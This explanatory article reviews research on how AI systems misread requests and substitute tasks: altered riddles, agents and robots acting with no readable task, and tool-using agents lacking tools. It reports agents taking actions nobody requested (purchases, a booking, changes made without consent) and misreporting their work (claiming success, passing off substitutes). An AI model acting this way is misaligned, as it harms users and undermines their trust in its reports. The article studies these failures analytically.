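The drop was much smaller in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that in mathematics a model first calculates the answer and then finds that it isn't listed. In business ethics it has to compare the options, and one will always look best.

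In medicine, picking the best of several wrong options could do harm. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study in JAMA Network Open led by Suhana Bedi, replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers" in 100 questions from a medical exam benchmark. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them. In the study's example, the original answer was "Reassurance", so after its removal, a model had to reject all the other original options. The researchers tested six models, including the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and asked them all to reason step by step. Accuracy fell by up to 38%.

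There are two reasons to interpret these drops cautiously. Students also find such questions harder, and in one study that Tam and colleagues cite, average scores fell from 61% to 42% when "None of the above" was the right answer. Tam and colleagues also used GPT-4o to decide which of the thousands of MMLU questions suited the change. It agreed with human reviewers on only 72% of a sample of 200, so some of the changed questions may still have had a defensible answer among the remaining options. In the medical study, a clinician checked every question to avoid this problem, but the study was much smaller.

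GPT-5-mini recognised 89% of out-of-scope requests, while larger models did badly here. This may be because GPT-5-mini is newer and its instructions described exactly when to use the "out of scope" label. How often a model has seen such an answer probably matters too. Only about 2.5% of the original MMLU questions offer "None of the above", and if other exams are similar, a model will rarely have seen it as the right answer.

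Training can change this, but it can also introduce new errors. Tam and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on examples that included "None of the above". When that was the right answer, the model's accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, and its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed the same. But when "None of the above" was a wrong option, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7%, presumably because the model now chose it too often. A banking assistant trained this way would send money to the three friends less often, but more often tell customers that it couldn't freeze their cards.

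### From puzzles to ordinary requests

A fair objection is that researchers built all these questions to mislead. A famous riddle appears on thousands of websites in nearly the same words, and very few ordinary requests closely resemble a text that well known. People rarely ask an assistant why six eggs minus five leaves one, and anyone who got a strange answer about a basket could ask again. Fascendini and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply beyond riddles, and Jang and colleagues say much the same about applying theirs beyond mathematics and puzzles.

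Because of this objection, a score of 50.7% on altered riddles can't be used to estimate how often assistants misread unusual requests. That rate depends on how often a real request closely resembles a much more common one but differs from it in a way that matters, and none of these studies measured that.

It is less convincing as a reason to ignore the studies. With most ordinary requests, the usual response is also the right one, so a good response doesn't reveal whether the model took in the details. The usual response to the altered questions is wrong, so they show something the original riddles alone could not, which is that a model can recall a familiar question so well that it answers the new one worse. Outside riddles, models also misread requests in real coding sessions, and agents sometimes act when they have no readable task at all.

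The closest everyday equivalent is probably a standard task with one unusual condition. Suppose the dinner-bill customer asks a general-purpose assistant to split $160 among four people, but to add Ben's share to Ana's because she owes him money. A current model would very likely get this right, because people divide bills in many ways and the training data reflects that. The risk should be greater when one version of a task is far more common than the others, as when a programmer wants a standard piece of code with one deliberate change.

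The banking assistant with three intents can't represent a request to split a bill. Qwen3-32B's reasoning nearly always took the altered puzzles' new conditions into account, so it could represent those puzzles, but it gave the usual puzzle too much weight. In Bayesian terms, the right goal is in the hypothesis space but has a low prior. This is a milder fault than misspecification, where the right goal is missing from the space, because further evidence can make up for a low prior. More explanation from the user should therefore help a language model, but it can't help an assistant that has no suitable intent.

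Instructions that warn models against misreading have helped only somewhat so far. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote a prompt that told models to read each puzzle twice and not to assume a "standard" interpretation. It raised the accuracy of five open models by 5 to 10 percentage points, but four of the five still got fewer than 40% of the variants right. These were small models, and newer ones may respond better. The best hint in the study by Jang and colleagues closed less than a third of the gap between the altered and the original AIME problems. Someone also has to expect a misreading to write such an instruction, and most users can't know which of their requests resembles something a model has seen thousands of times.

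## Agents that follow the situation and not the task

In the altered riddles, familiar wording led models to a familiar answer. An agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, can also go wrong because its surroundings and earlier steps suggest what usually comes next. For example, a household robot that has picked up a book and moved to a shelf may put the book there, even though its owner wanted it on the desk.

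### Acting when the task reads "xxxx"

The book example comes from *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). To see how much agents depend on the task description, the researchers took 400 situations from partway through recorded runs in three text-based simulations: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (simple science experiments) and WebShop (online shopping). They replaced every copy of the task with "xxxx" but kept the earlier steps, the current observation and the available actions. Five models had to give some analysis and then either act or ask the user a question, ten times per situation. The table shows how often they acted.

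| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |

Liu and colleagues then sorted the situations by whether the context suggested a concrete next step. An agent that has picked up a cellphone and reached a closed safe can open the safe. If it has picked up the phone but not gone anywhere yet, the context doesn't settle where it should go. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses in the first kind of situation and 28.9% in the second. In ScienceWorld, it acted in 60% and 2%. Qwen3-8B acted almost as often in the second kind as in the first, with rates of 95.4% and 99.5% in ALFWorld. The two groups of situations may differ in other ways, because the researchers sorted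 existing situations and adjusted some of the ALFWorld and ScienceWorld labels by hand.

Some models noted that the task was missing and acted anyway. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did this in 920 of its 960 WebShop actions, and a language model acting as judge classified all 920 as depending on details the user had not given. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that nobody had stated the goal. It had already selected grey curtains, so it reasoned that the user must want grey ("otherwise why click it?") and bought them.

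That inference has some basis, because the earlier clicks come from a run in which the agent had a real task, so they are evidence of what the task was. But they don't show whether the agent had already made a mistake. A purchase is also hard to undo, while asking a question had no downside in this test. Other actions, such as looking around, are harmless under almost any goal, so the figures in the table are not error rates.

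Real users rarely type "xxxx", so a second experiment used damaged instructions. For example, "Put a kettle in the shelf" became "kettle shelf", and a rule for sorting objects into a red or a green box no longer named the colours. An agent that asked a relevant question received the full task, but the agents asked nothing in 82% of 2,250 episodes. Not asking did little harm to the stronger models in ALFWorld, because "kettle shelf" is clear enough. GPT-5.6-Sol never asked there and succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 95% with the full description. In ScienceWorld, where the missing details mattered more, its success rate fell from 84% to 52%. It failed 62 episodes with the damaged task that it had completed with the full one, and in 59 of those it had not asked a question.

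### Robots that move without an instruction

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on robots in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*. A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The paper tested six of these models in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks. The instruction was either empty, "do something" or "xxx". Each model ran 200 episodes with each of these inputs, and none held still in any of them. When the instruction was empty, five of the six models completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94% of episodes. The sixth rarely completed a task but nearly always reached for the stove.

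Their explanation starts with the training data. Every demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is done, and some datasets even leave out the moments when the arm is still. The data therefore contains no examples of waiting.

Two of the models, both versions of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, were also told to do a different task in the same kitchen, and did so in 92% and 96% of episodes. When told to do something impossible, such as "eat the cream cheese", they still completed some ordinary kitchen task in 61% and 73% of episodes. The models used the instruction to choose among tasks, but like a classifier without an out-of-scope label, they had no way to respond that none of the tasks fit.

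Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction did not stop any of the six models. A more successful method compares the robot's first planned movements with those it would make under an empty instruction, and holds the arm still if they are nearly the same. This worked for five models, but on the sixth, π0.5, it blocked 22% of genuine instructions and let through 34% of the "xxx" episodes.

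The researchers also trained three copies of GR00T to hold still when the instruction was empty or meaningless. These copies never completed a task in 1,800 episodes with such instructions, although the arm often drifted in two of the copies. But they had not learned to recognise requests they could not carry out. When the instruction named an object that wasn't there, they completed some other task in 66% to 70% of episodes, about as often as a copy without this training.

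### A new task and the old action

An agent that can act without a task might still follow a task when it is given one. To test this, Liu and colleagues took recorded situations and replaced each task with one that made the next recorded action wrong. For example, if the recorded action was to select a blue product, the new task might be to select a red one. They replayed each case to check that the new task was still achievable, and ended up with 458 pairs of tasks.

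They then fine-tuned seven open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on demonstrations that included the full task. Fine-tuning means further training on a narrower set of examples. The table shows how often four of these models repeated the recorded action, even though it was now wrong, before fine-tuning and after 800 training steps.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
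| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% → 14.3% | 0.6% → 6.6% | 7.4% → 12.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% → 18.9% | 1.0% → 9.1% | 6.3% → 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% → 42.9% | 0.0% → 16.3% | 0.1% → 19.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 6.0% → 55.0% | 2.2% → 33.1% | 4.9% → 22.9% |

The rate rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and simulation. The exception was Qwen3-4B in WebShop, where it fell from 10.0% to 8.6%. Part of the increase may reflect growing competence, because a model that can't yet produce a valid action can't repeat the recorded one either. But the models had probably learned the format by step 20, and the rate still rose between step 20 and step 800 in the same 20 combinations.

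Most responses did change with the task. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on all three simulations together, the model repeated the old action in 11% of WebShop responses and took a verified correct step towards the new goal in 78%.

Making the model state the task first did not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on demonstrations that each began by restating the task, but the old actions still became more frequent during training. In one test, the model was holding a cellphone next to a drawer, and the new task was to put two cellphones in a safe. The model restated the task correctly but then put the phone in the drawer, which was the recorded action.

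Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* They replaced an agent's written reasoning with reasoning that supported a different action. The longer the agent had trained, the more often it ignored the substitute and took the action its prompt suggested. This suggests that a correct sentence in the reasoning may have little effect on the action. It doesn't show that the agent neglected the task itself, because the prompt included the task as well as the history.

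Robots can fail this test far more often. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked four robot models for a different object in a familiar scene. The new object was visible and within reach. In simulation, the robots went for the old object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. On real robots, two of the models picked up the old object in 74% and 91% of trials, and the new one in 6% and 3%.

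Some published figures of this kind are unreliable. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports that the evaluation code released with LIBERO-PRO, a widely used robot benchmark, gave the robot the original instruction even when it scored a changed task. With that error fixed, π0.5 still scored only 11% on the changed-object tasks, while a simple script given the location of every object scored 90%.

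### Why training could teach this

Fine-tuning rewards a model for predicting the demonstrated action. Suppose a demonstration shows someone choosing grey curtains and then buying them. A model can predict the purchase by checking that the curtains match the task, or by learning that people usually buy once they have selected every option. Both methods fit the example equally well.

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) shows how little a model can lose by ignoring the instruction. Let a be the action, v what the robot sees and ℓ the instruction. Then

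H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

where H is entropy, a measure of remaining uncertainty. The left side is how much reading the instruction can improve the prediction of the action. The right side is how uncertain the instruction is to someone who can already see the scene. If 99 of 100 demonstrations in a certain kitchen are of the same task and the other one is of a second task, reading the instruction improves the average prediction by at most 0.056 nats. If the two tasks are equally common, the limit is 0.69 nats, about 12 times as much.

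Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, tested how well a robot model performs when it is trained without instructions. It succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated tabletop tasks, while a model with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time. In three parts of another benchmark, LIBERO, each scene had only one task, and the model without instructions scored between 86% and 99.6%. In the fourth part, where the same scene allowed several tasks, it scored 9.8%, compared with 97.4% with instructions. A high score in the first three parts therefore doesn't show that a robot uses its instructions.

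Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, tested the cause more directly by swapping the instructions given to trained robots. One type of model completed the new task in 97% of trials in a scene where only the instruction identified the task, but never in scenes where the layout identified it. A single model trained on both kinds of scene scored 98% and 0%, so learning to follow instructions in one kind did not carry over to the other. This also explains why GR00T followed new instructions well in the kitchen with ten tasks but failed when Jiang and colleagues changed the object.

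The data are only part of the cause. Under the same test, π0.5 followed the swapped instruction in 28% of episodes. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several robot models on the same two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then switched the angles. Some models did the task that matched the camera angle instead of the instruction, while others never did. The result depended partly on which vision-language model the robot model was built on, but neither that model's size nor its general test scores predicted it.

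### What attention can and cannot show

When a language model produces a word, it gives each earlier word a weight, called attention, that affects how much information it takes from that word. Liu and colleagues tracked these weights as the seven models trained, measuring them each time on the same 500 prompts and responses per simulation. Attention to the task description fell overall, and attention to the current observation rose. In 20 of the 21 combinations, most of the model's attention units gave the task less weight at the end of training than at the start.

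This fits the proposed cause but doesn't prove that the models used the task less. Later words can carry information from the task description, so a model can use that information without attending to the description directly. Liu and colleagues point this out, and ran the task-replacement test partly for that reason.

Results from robots also show that attention can be misleading. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but both the attention and the arm stayed on the tomato sauce. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of two objects and gave π0.5 its usual instruction. Its attention followed the requested object to the new position, but the arm went to the old position in 121 of 200 episodes.

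Researchers blocked parts of the model to find out what controlled the robot's arm. The instruction can affect the arm's movement through the image, by helping to locate the named object, or it can affect the movement directly. With nothing blocked, the robot reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The direct route was apparently steering the arm to the object's old position from memory. Blocking that route hardly changed the model's attention to the moved object, so measuring attention alone would not have revealed the effect.

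When Zhang and colleagues asked six models for a different object in an unchanged scene, three mostly went to where that object had been in training. The other three mostly went where the scene's original task would have taken them. Both groups went to a familiar place, so the mistake can come from the instruction as well as from the scene.

### Penalising a shrinking contrast

The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose is called Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood, or TPNLL. Negative log-likelihood is a cost that is low when the model considers a response likely. For each training example, they calculate the average cost per token (a word or part of a word) of the demonstrated response under its real task, L_right. They then replace the task with a similar but different one, keep everything else the same, and calculate L_wrong. The ratio

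ρ = L_wrong / L_right

measures how much the task matters to the prediction. If the model predicts the response from the context alone, both costs are the same and ρ is 1. A frozen copy of the model from the start of training provides a reference value, ρ₀, for each example. The training then minimises

usual loss + 0.3 × average of max(0, ln ρ₀ − ln ρ)

so the penalty applies only when the ratio falls below its starting value.

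Suppose that before training, the model's loss on the response is 1.2 under the wrong task and 1.0 under the right one, so the ratio ρ₀ is 1.2. Later, the losses are 0.21 and 0.20. The model has become much better at predicting the response, but ρ is only 1.05 because it now predicts the response almost equally well under either task. The penalty is 0.3 × ln(1.2 / 1.05), or about 0.04. If the wrong-task loss had fallen only to 0.30, ρ would be 1.5 and there would be no penalty.

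TPNLL raised Qwen3-8B's average success rate from 42.5% to 47.6% on types of task and product held out of training. The gain was clearest in ScienceWorld, where the rate rose from 25.4% to 32.3%. The ALFWorld gain was 4.5 percentage points, about as much as results varied between runs. The average also rose for Qwen3-14B, from 47.1% to 52.6%, and for Llama-3.1-8B, from 36.8% to 40.1%. Using a random wrong task instead of a similar one removed most of the benefit, perhaps because the demonstrated response is already unlikely under an unrelated task.

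TPNLL reduced the repetition of old actions but did not eliminate it. One version of TPNLL is for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. Before training, Qwen3-4B repeated the old action in 10% of WebShop responses. That rate rose to 35% after ordinary training and to 28% after training with TPNLL.

Liu and colleagues ran all their training experiments on fairly small open models in simulations with a limited range of tasks, where context predicts the next action unusually well. These experiments don't show whether companies' much larger and more varied training has the same effect. GPT-5.6-Sol acted without a readable task, but nobody has tested whether its training made it more likely to do so.

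Research on goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its assigned goal, provides some evidence that earlier steps can pull agents away from their task. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that agents drifted more when their history contained more examples of other behaviour. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), newer agents running a simulated hedge fund kept to their goal under pressure, but when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction.

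## Carrying out a substitute task without saying so

An agent that departs from its task does more harm when the user doesn't find out. Suppose the dinner-bill customer now has a general-purpose assistant that is connected to their bank account, calendar and email but has no tool for requesting money. The customer asks it to split the $160 bill with three friends. It works out that each friend owes $40, adds three calendar reminders for the customer to ask for the money, and replies, "All done! I've split the bill with Ana, Ben and Chloe." The customer assumes the friends have received payment requests, but the assistant hasn't sent any.

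This is silent substitution, which means carrying out a different task from the one requested without telling the user. The assistant couldn't do what the customer wanted, so it did a related task that its tools allowed, and did it well. It then used the customer's own words, "split the bill", to describe the result, which was only some arithmetic and three reminders.

A substitute task is harder to notice than a failed one, which usually leaves a sign such as an error message or a blank page. The result is fluent, complete and close to the request, and the amounts and names are right, so a quick check finds nothing wrong. Nothing in the reply gives the customer a reason to look for the payment requests, so they could easily miss that the requests don't exist.

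### When the right tool is missing

Researchers can test for this by removing a tool that the task needs, so they know the model can't do what the user asked. In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) gave models 3,652 questions with four possible responses: call a tool, ask for missing information, say that it can't answer, or answer directly. Answering directly was always wrong, because every question needed live data, a database or some other tool. For 1,295 questions, no available tool could provide the answer. These questions were deliberately close to what the tools could do. For example, a model that can look up student records might be asked for the students' grades.

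Eight open models, all from 2024, chose the right response between 42.7% and 50.9% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of three OpenAI models, scored 64.3% on a sample of 300 questions. Most of the open models tended not to say that they couldn't answer. The Llama models tended to call a tool anyway, while the Qwen and xLAM models often invented an answer or asked for more information. Asking for more information was a mistake here because it implied that the task was possible.

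Models are better at ignoring a tool that is unrelated to the question. On an existing test with mostly unrelated tools, xLAM 7B correctly avoided calling one 79.8% of the time, the best result of the eight open models, but it had the worst result on When2Call. The scores aren't fully comparable because the existing test checks only whether the model called a tool, while When2Call also requires it to pick the right alternative.

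Training on similar questions helped but could also make a model too cautious. One small model's score rose from 47.8% to 67.8%, while its accuracy on requests that needed a tool fell from 57.9% to 51.7%. Ross and colleagues got a better result by training a somewhat larger model on pairs of right and wrong responses. Its score rose from 49.1% to 70.0%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary tool use.

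Agents have to make this choice repeatedly during a task. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on a benchmark of longer conversations. In some of them, a function the model needs is missing for one turn and available again on the next. While it is missing, the model should say that it can't do what the user wants.

In one conversation, a user asked a car-control agent to fill the tank and start the engine, but the refuelling function was hidden. The model, Qwen3-8B, started the engine without saying it had skipped the refuelling. A driver who hears the engine start has little reason to check the fuel gauge. The same model handled the request well when only a detail was missing. When a user asked it to fill up the car without giving an amount, it asked how many litres they wanted.

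xLAM-2-8b, a model specialised in calling tools, made a different error. A user asked to buy shares in Tesla while the function for placing orders was hidden. The model called the function anyway, with the correct details, and called it again when it reappeared, which created a duplicate order. Zhao and colleagues audited 78 conversations in which this model should have declined but didn't, and it had called the hidden function in 92.3% of them. (The auditors were two instances of another language model, Claude Opus 4.7.) This isn't substitution, because the model was still trying to do what the user wanted. In another example, an agent without the function it needed made up a login and then made a booking that the user hadn't requested.

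### Tests that pass the substitute

The benchmark's score misses many of these errors. It checks whether the simulated system, such as the car or the trading account, ends up in the right state, and it skips the turn on which the model should have declined. Since the hidden function comes back on the next turn, a model that improvised can still pass. For conversations with a hidden function, the table shows how often six of the models declined at any point and how often they passed.

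| Model | Declined | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40.0% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0% | 41.0% |
| xLAM-2-8b | 10.0% | 73.5% |
| xLAM-2-70b | 17.0% | 76.5% |

xLAM-2-70b had the highest overall score of all 26 models, so a company that chose by score would prefer it to GPT-5.4, which declined almost four times as often. The figures for declining are approximate. Zhao and colleagues searched for certain phrases, and a message that declines one part of a request while calling a tool for another counts only as a tool call. They may therefore have missed some cases of openly partial help.

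They also tested what happens if an agent stops instead of improvising. On turns where the model should have declined or asked a question, they replaced suspicious tool calls with a fixed message, so the agent took no action. Across six models and two kinds of conversation, the pass rate rose in 11 of the 12 combinations and was unchanged in the other. For xLAM-2-8b with a hidden function, it rose from 73.5% to 82.0%, because the model no longer made unwanted changes that it had to work around later.

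This worked only because the benchmark identified the turns on which a tool call was wrong. In another version, a detector blocked the first suspicious call in the conversation and prompted the model to respond without a tool. The pass rate then fell in 11 of the 12 combinations, largely because the detector often fired on turns where the model needed to call a tool. In real use, a missing feature is also unlikely to become available one message later.

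A better test would compare what the agent did with what the user meant. *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (Schneier and Raghavan, July 2026) proposes such a measure. Evaluators would give agents tempting shortcuts and some tasks that can't be done honestly, then judge the results by how a reasonable person would have understood the request. In one example, an assistant deals with a user's spam calls by changing the user's phone number. More harmful failures would count more heavily. Evaluators would also measure how much useful work the agent does, since a model could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing everything or asking endless questions.

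### Scripts in place of answers

Chat logs show how people react to substitutes. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) screened 11,429 conversations about Python programming from 2023 and 2024 for *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*. The chatbot used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and had no tools, so it couldn't run code, open web pages or produce images. In 450 of the conversations, the user seemed to expect something the chatbot couldn't do.

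The chatbot sometimes did a different task from the one requested. One user asked for 56⁷⁹ × 9,206 and received a Python script for calculating it. When the user asked what Python would answer, the chatbot replied that it had no Python interpreter. Another user wanted a picture of a mathematical function, received code for drawing one, and objected, "no, I mean, directly draw a plot in this chat window".

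The users who asked for a number and got a script could see that they hadn't got what they asked for. In other replies, the substitution wasn't obvious. One user gave the chatbot eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The chatbot replied with a script and an "output" showing two combinations. Both added up to 389, but each included a number that wasn't on the user's list, so a user who checked only the sums would have thought they were correct. In another conversation, the chatbot summarised a web page it couldn't open, and the summary described a different method from the one on the page.

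The chatbot explicitly said it couldn't do something in 30.7% of the 450 conversations. The rate was 62.9% when users wanted images or other non-text output, but only 25.3% when they expected the chatbot to have internet access. A text-only chatbot can write a plausible summary of a page it hasn't read much more easily than it can fake a picture.

This may have affected what users learned. O'Brien and colleagues used IP addresses to roughly identify people. Of those who expected internet access, 18% did so in more than one conversation, while none of the 62 who asked for non-text output did so again. Perhaps seeing the request fail corrected their false belief, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that people whose requests visibly failed may simply have stopped using the chatbot.

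Many current assistants can run code and browse the web, so these particular gaps matter less now. The study also can't show how often users welcomed a substitute, because for calculations, running code and images, the researchers excluded conversations in which the user seemed to accept a script as the answer.

### Misreadings in real coding sessions

Coding agents have more tools, and their mistakes can affect a whole project. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, recorded up to April 2026. The developers used agents such as Cursor and Claude Code, in a code editor or from the command line.

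GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass removed almost half of them, for example because the developer hadn't expressed dissatisfaction, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% genuine. GPT-5.4 then labelled the kinds of failure in each episode, and its labels matched the experts' on 84% of a sample of 100.

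Agents misread the developer's intent in 26.95% of the episodes and reported their own work inaccurately in 22.58%. The most common failure, at 38.33%, was breaking an explicit instruction. An episode could have more than one label.

The misreadings were usually plausible. When one developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages, the agent built infinite scroll, which loads more items as the user moves down the page. In 44.1% of the misreadings, the request left out something important. Agents also sometimes treated a question about the code as permission to change it.

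Inaccurate reports included claims that tests, uploads or deployments had succeeded when the developer's next message showed that they hadn't. Many of these reports probably described failed attempts at the right task, since inaccurate reports and faulty code occurred in the same sessions more often than chance would predict. Neither percentage measures silent substitution, because an agent can report falsely on the right task or misread a request and still describe clearly what it built.

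The study includes only failures that a developer objected to in the conversation, which is a major limitation. It leaves out any misreading that the developer never noticed or quietly fixed. Suppose agents break 1,000 explicit instructions and misread 1,000 requests, and developers object to 90% of the broken instructions but only 50% of the misreadings. The data would then contain 900 broken instructions and 500 misreadings, although the two were equally common. Silent substitutions are especially likely to be missing from the data, because users who aren't told about a substitution have little reason to object.

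The same limit affects the finding that agents corrected themselves without being told in just 3% of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution. Episodes were included because a developer had objected, so the data leave out most of the misreadings that agents corrected before a developer objected.

In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. Tang and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the agents are safe, because developers were often there to catch the errors. Command-line agents tend to get larger jobs with less supervision, and when they caused damage, it more often extended beyond the code, for example to live websites.

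Episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, so agents seem to be improving, or developers are objecting less. Inaccurate reports grew as a share of episodes. That growth wasn't statistically significant for editor-based or command-line agents separately, so part of it may come from the shift towards command-line agents.

### Honest mistakes and knowing under-delivery

An agent that builds infinite scroll and reports that it has added pagination may be making an honest mistake, because its report matches its understanding of the request. In knowing under-delivery, the model recognises that its work falls short of the request but doesn't tell the user. For example, an agent might check only half of a long document, know this, and still report that it checked all of it.

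It is often hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred. Qwen3-8B's actions would look the same whether it had identified that it couldn't refuel the car or had dropped that part of the request. Written reasoning sometimes helps, as when agents noted that their task read only "xxxx" and acted anyway.

Honesty training can make agents less likely to knowingly do less than they were asked, but it does much less to prevent honest mistakes. An agent that thinks "pagination" means infinite scrolling will honestly report that it added pagination. Agents should therefore describe what they did instead of repeating the wording of the request. If the agent writes that new items load as the user scrolls, the developer is more likely to spot the error.

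### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, tells them to follow instructions unless a request falls into certain categories that call for refusal or a safer form of help. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that when instructions from different sources conflict, the model should follow the "letter and spirit" of those with higher authority.

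The rules most relevant to substitution are more recent. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes two principles for agents, added in September 2025. An agent may take only actions that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, and it should minimise irreversible actions and disclose them. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises.

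Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. It may help with part of a task or suggest another approach, but it shouldn't do something different from the request unless the user asks for that. If it holds back, it mustn't present a weaker result as its full effort.

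OpenAI's principles for agents are mainly about permission, so they clearly rule out the unrequested booking. They apply less clearly to the calendar reminders, which are harmless and which the customer might well have agreed to. Anthropic treats passing off a weaker result as a form of dishonesty, so its rule applies to a misleading report even when the action itself was harmless. However, a model can't disclose a substitution it hasn't noticed, whichever rules it follows. The rules also don't guarantee the behaviour. OpenAI presents its Model Spec as partly a target, so it doesn't always describe how current models act.

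### When a substitute is good enough

A near substitute is often useful. The result of 56⁷⁹ × 9,206 has 143 digits, and a language model without a calculator would probably get some of them wrong. A script gives the exact answer to anyone who can run Python, so it was arguably more helpful than a refusal or a guess. Many small choices don't need to be announced. As Schneier and Raghavan point out, a friend getting you coffee may pour it from a pot or buy it from a shop.

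When the substitute differs from the request in a way that matters, telling the user removes most of the harm and keeps the benefit. The assistant could have written, "I can't request money from your friends, so I've set reminders for you to ask them." The customer could then accept the reminders or send the requests from another app. A reasonable rule is to mention a difference if knowing about it would probably change what the user does. If an assistant reported every trivial choice, users would soon stop reading.

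Before sending a payment or deleting a file, the assistant needs to state its interpretation and wait for the user to agree, because telling the user afterwards is too late. A confirmation screen that reads "Send $40 to Ana" gives the dinner-bill customer a chance to notice that the money is going the wrong way.

Some assistants already offer something like this for longer tasks. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, can show a plan at the start so the user can redirect it while it works. OpenAI says this helps produce results closer to what users need, but gives no figures for how many misreadings users catch this way.

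Zhao and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on whether assistants get confirmation before acting. They examined simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a retailer, in which a written policy required the customer's explicit consent before any change to the database. GPT-5.4 obtained consent every time. Qwen3-14B obtained it for only 28.8% of its airline changes and 34.2% of its retail changes, and the changes it made without consent didn't lower its benchmark score.

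About a third of GPT-5.4's airline changes were in conversations that ended in failure, so consent didn't ensure a good outcome. Those failures may have had other causes, and the customers were simulated, so the results don't show how often a real person would notice a wrong plan. People may also approve a plan without reading it properly. Even stating the task correctly helps only if the agent then acts on it, and the household agent holding the cellphone didn't.

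## When declining or asking costs less than acting

Confirming a payment takes the customer a few seconds, but a payment sent the wrong way may be impossible to recover. Whether an assistant should act on a request therefore depends on both how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do.

### Chow's rule

The standard way to make this trade-off comes from work on classifiers that may decline to give an answer. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, trace it to a 1970 paper by Chow. Let q be the chance that the assistant has the goal right, w the cost of a wrong action and r the cost of abstaining. A right action costs nothing. Acting then costs (1 − q)w on average, and abstaining costs r whatever the goal is, so acting is cheaper when

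(1 − q)w < r, which is the same as q > 1 − r/w

Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so we can set r, the harm of abstaining, to 1, meaning one wasted message. If a wrong action is 10 times as bad, the assistant should act only when its chance of being right is above 90%. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 99%. If a wrong action is no worse than abstaining, the assistant may as well guess.

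An assistant therefore needs different confidence thresholds for different actions. A customer can unfreeze a card in a minute but may never get a payment back. If a wrong freeze does 10 units of harm and a wrong payment does 100, an assistant that is 95% sure should freeze the card but hold back the payment.

### Coverage and selective risk

Companies often can't say how many wasted messages are as bad as one wrong payment, but they can set a target for the error rate instead. Coverage is the share of requests the assistant acts on, and selective risk is its error rate among those. A bank could set a maximum selective risk and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise selective risk. Franc and colleagues proved that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's, differing only in the threshold. The assistant acts when the expected loss from acting is below the threshold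 and abstains when it is above.

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. For example, an assistant might rank ten requests from most to least confident, of which it would get the sixth, ninth and tenth wrong. If it acts on all ten, its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 30%. Acting on the top eight gives 80% coverage and 12.5% risk, and acting on the top five gives 50% coverage and no risk. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied this favourable case, in which a classifier can eliminate all its errors by giving up some coverage, and proposed an algorithm that learns to do this.

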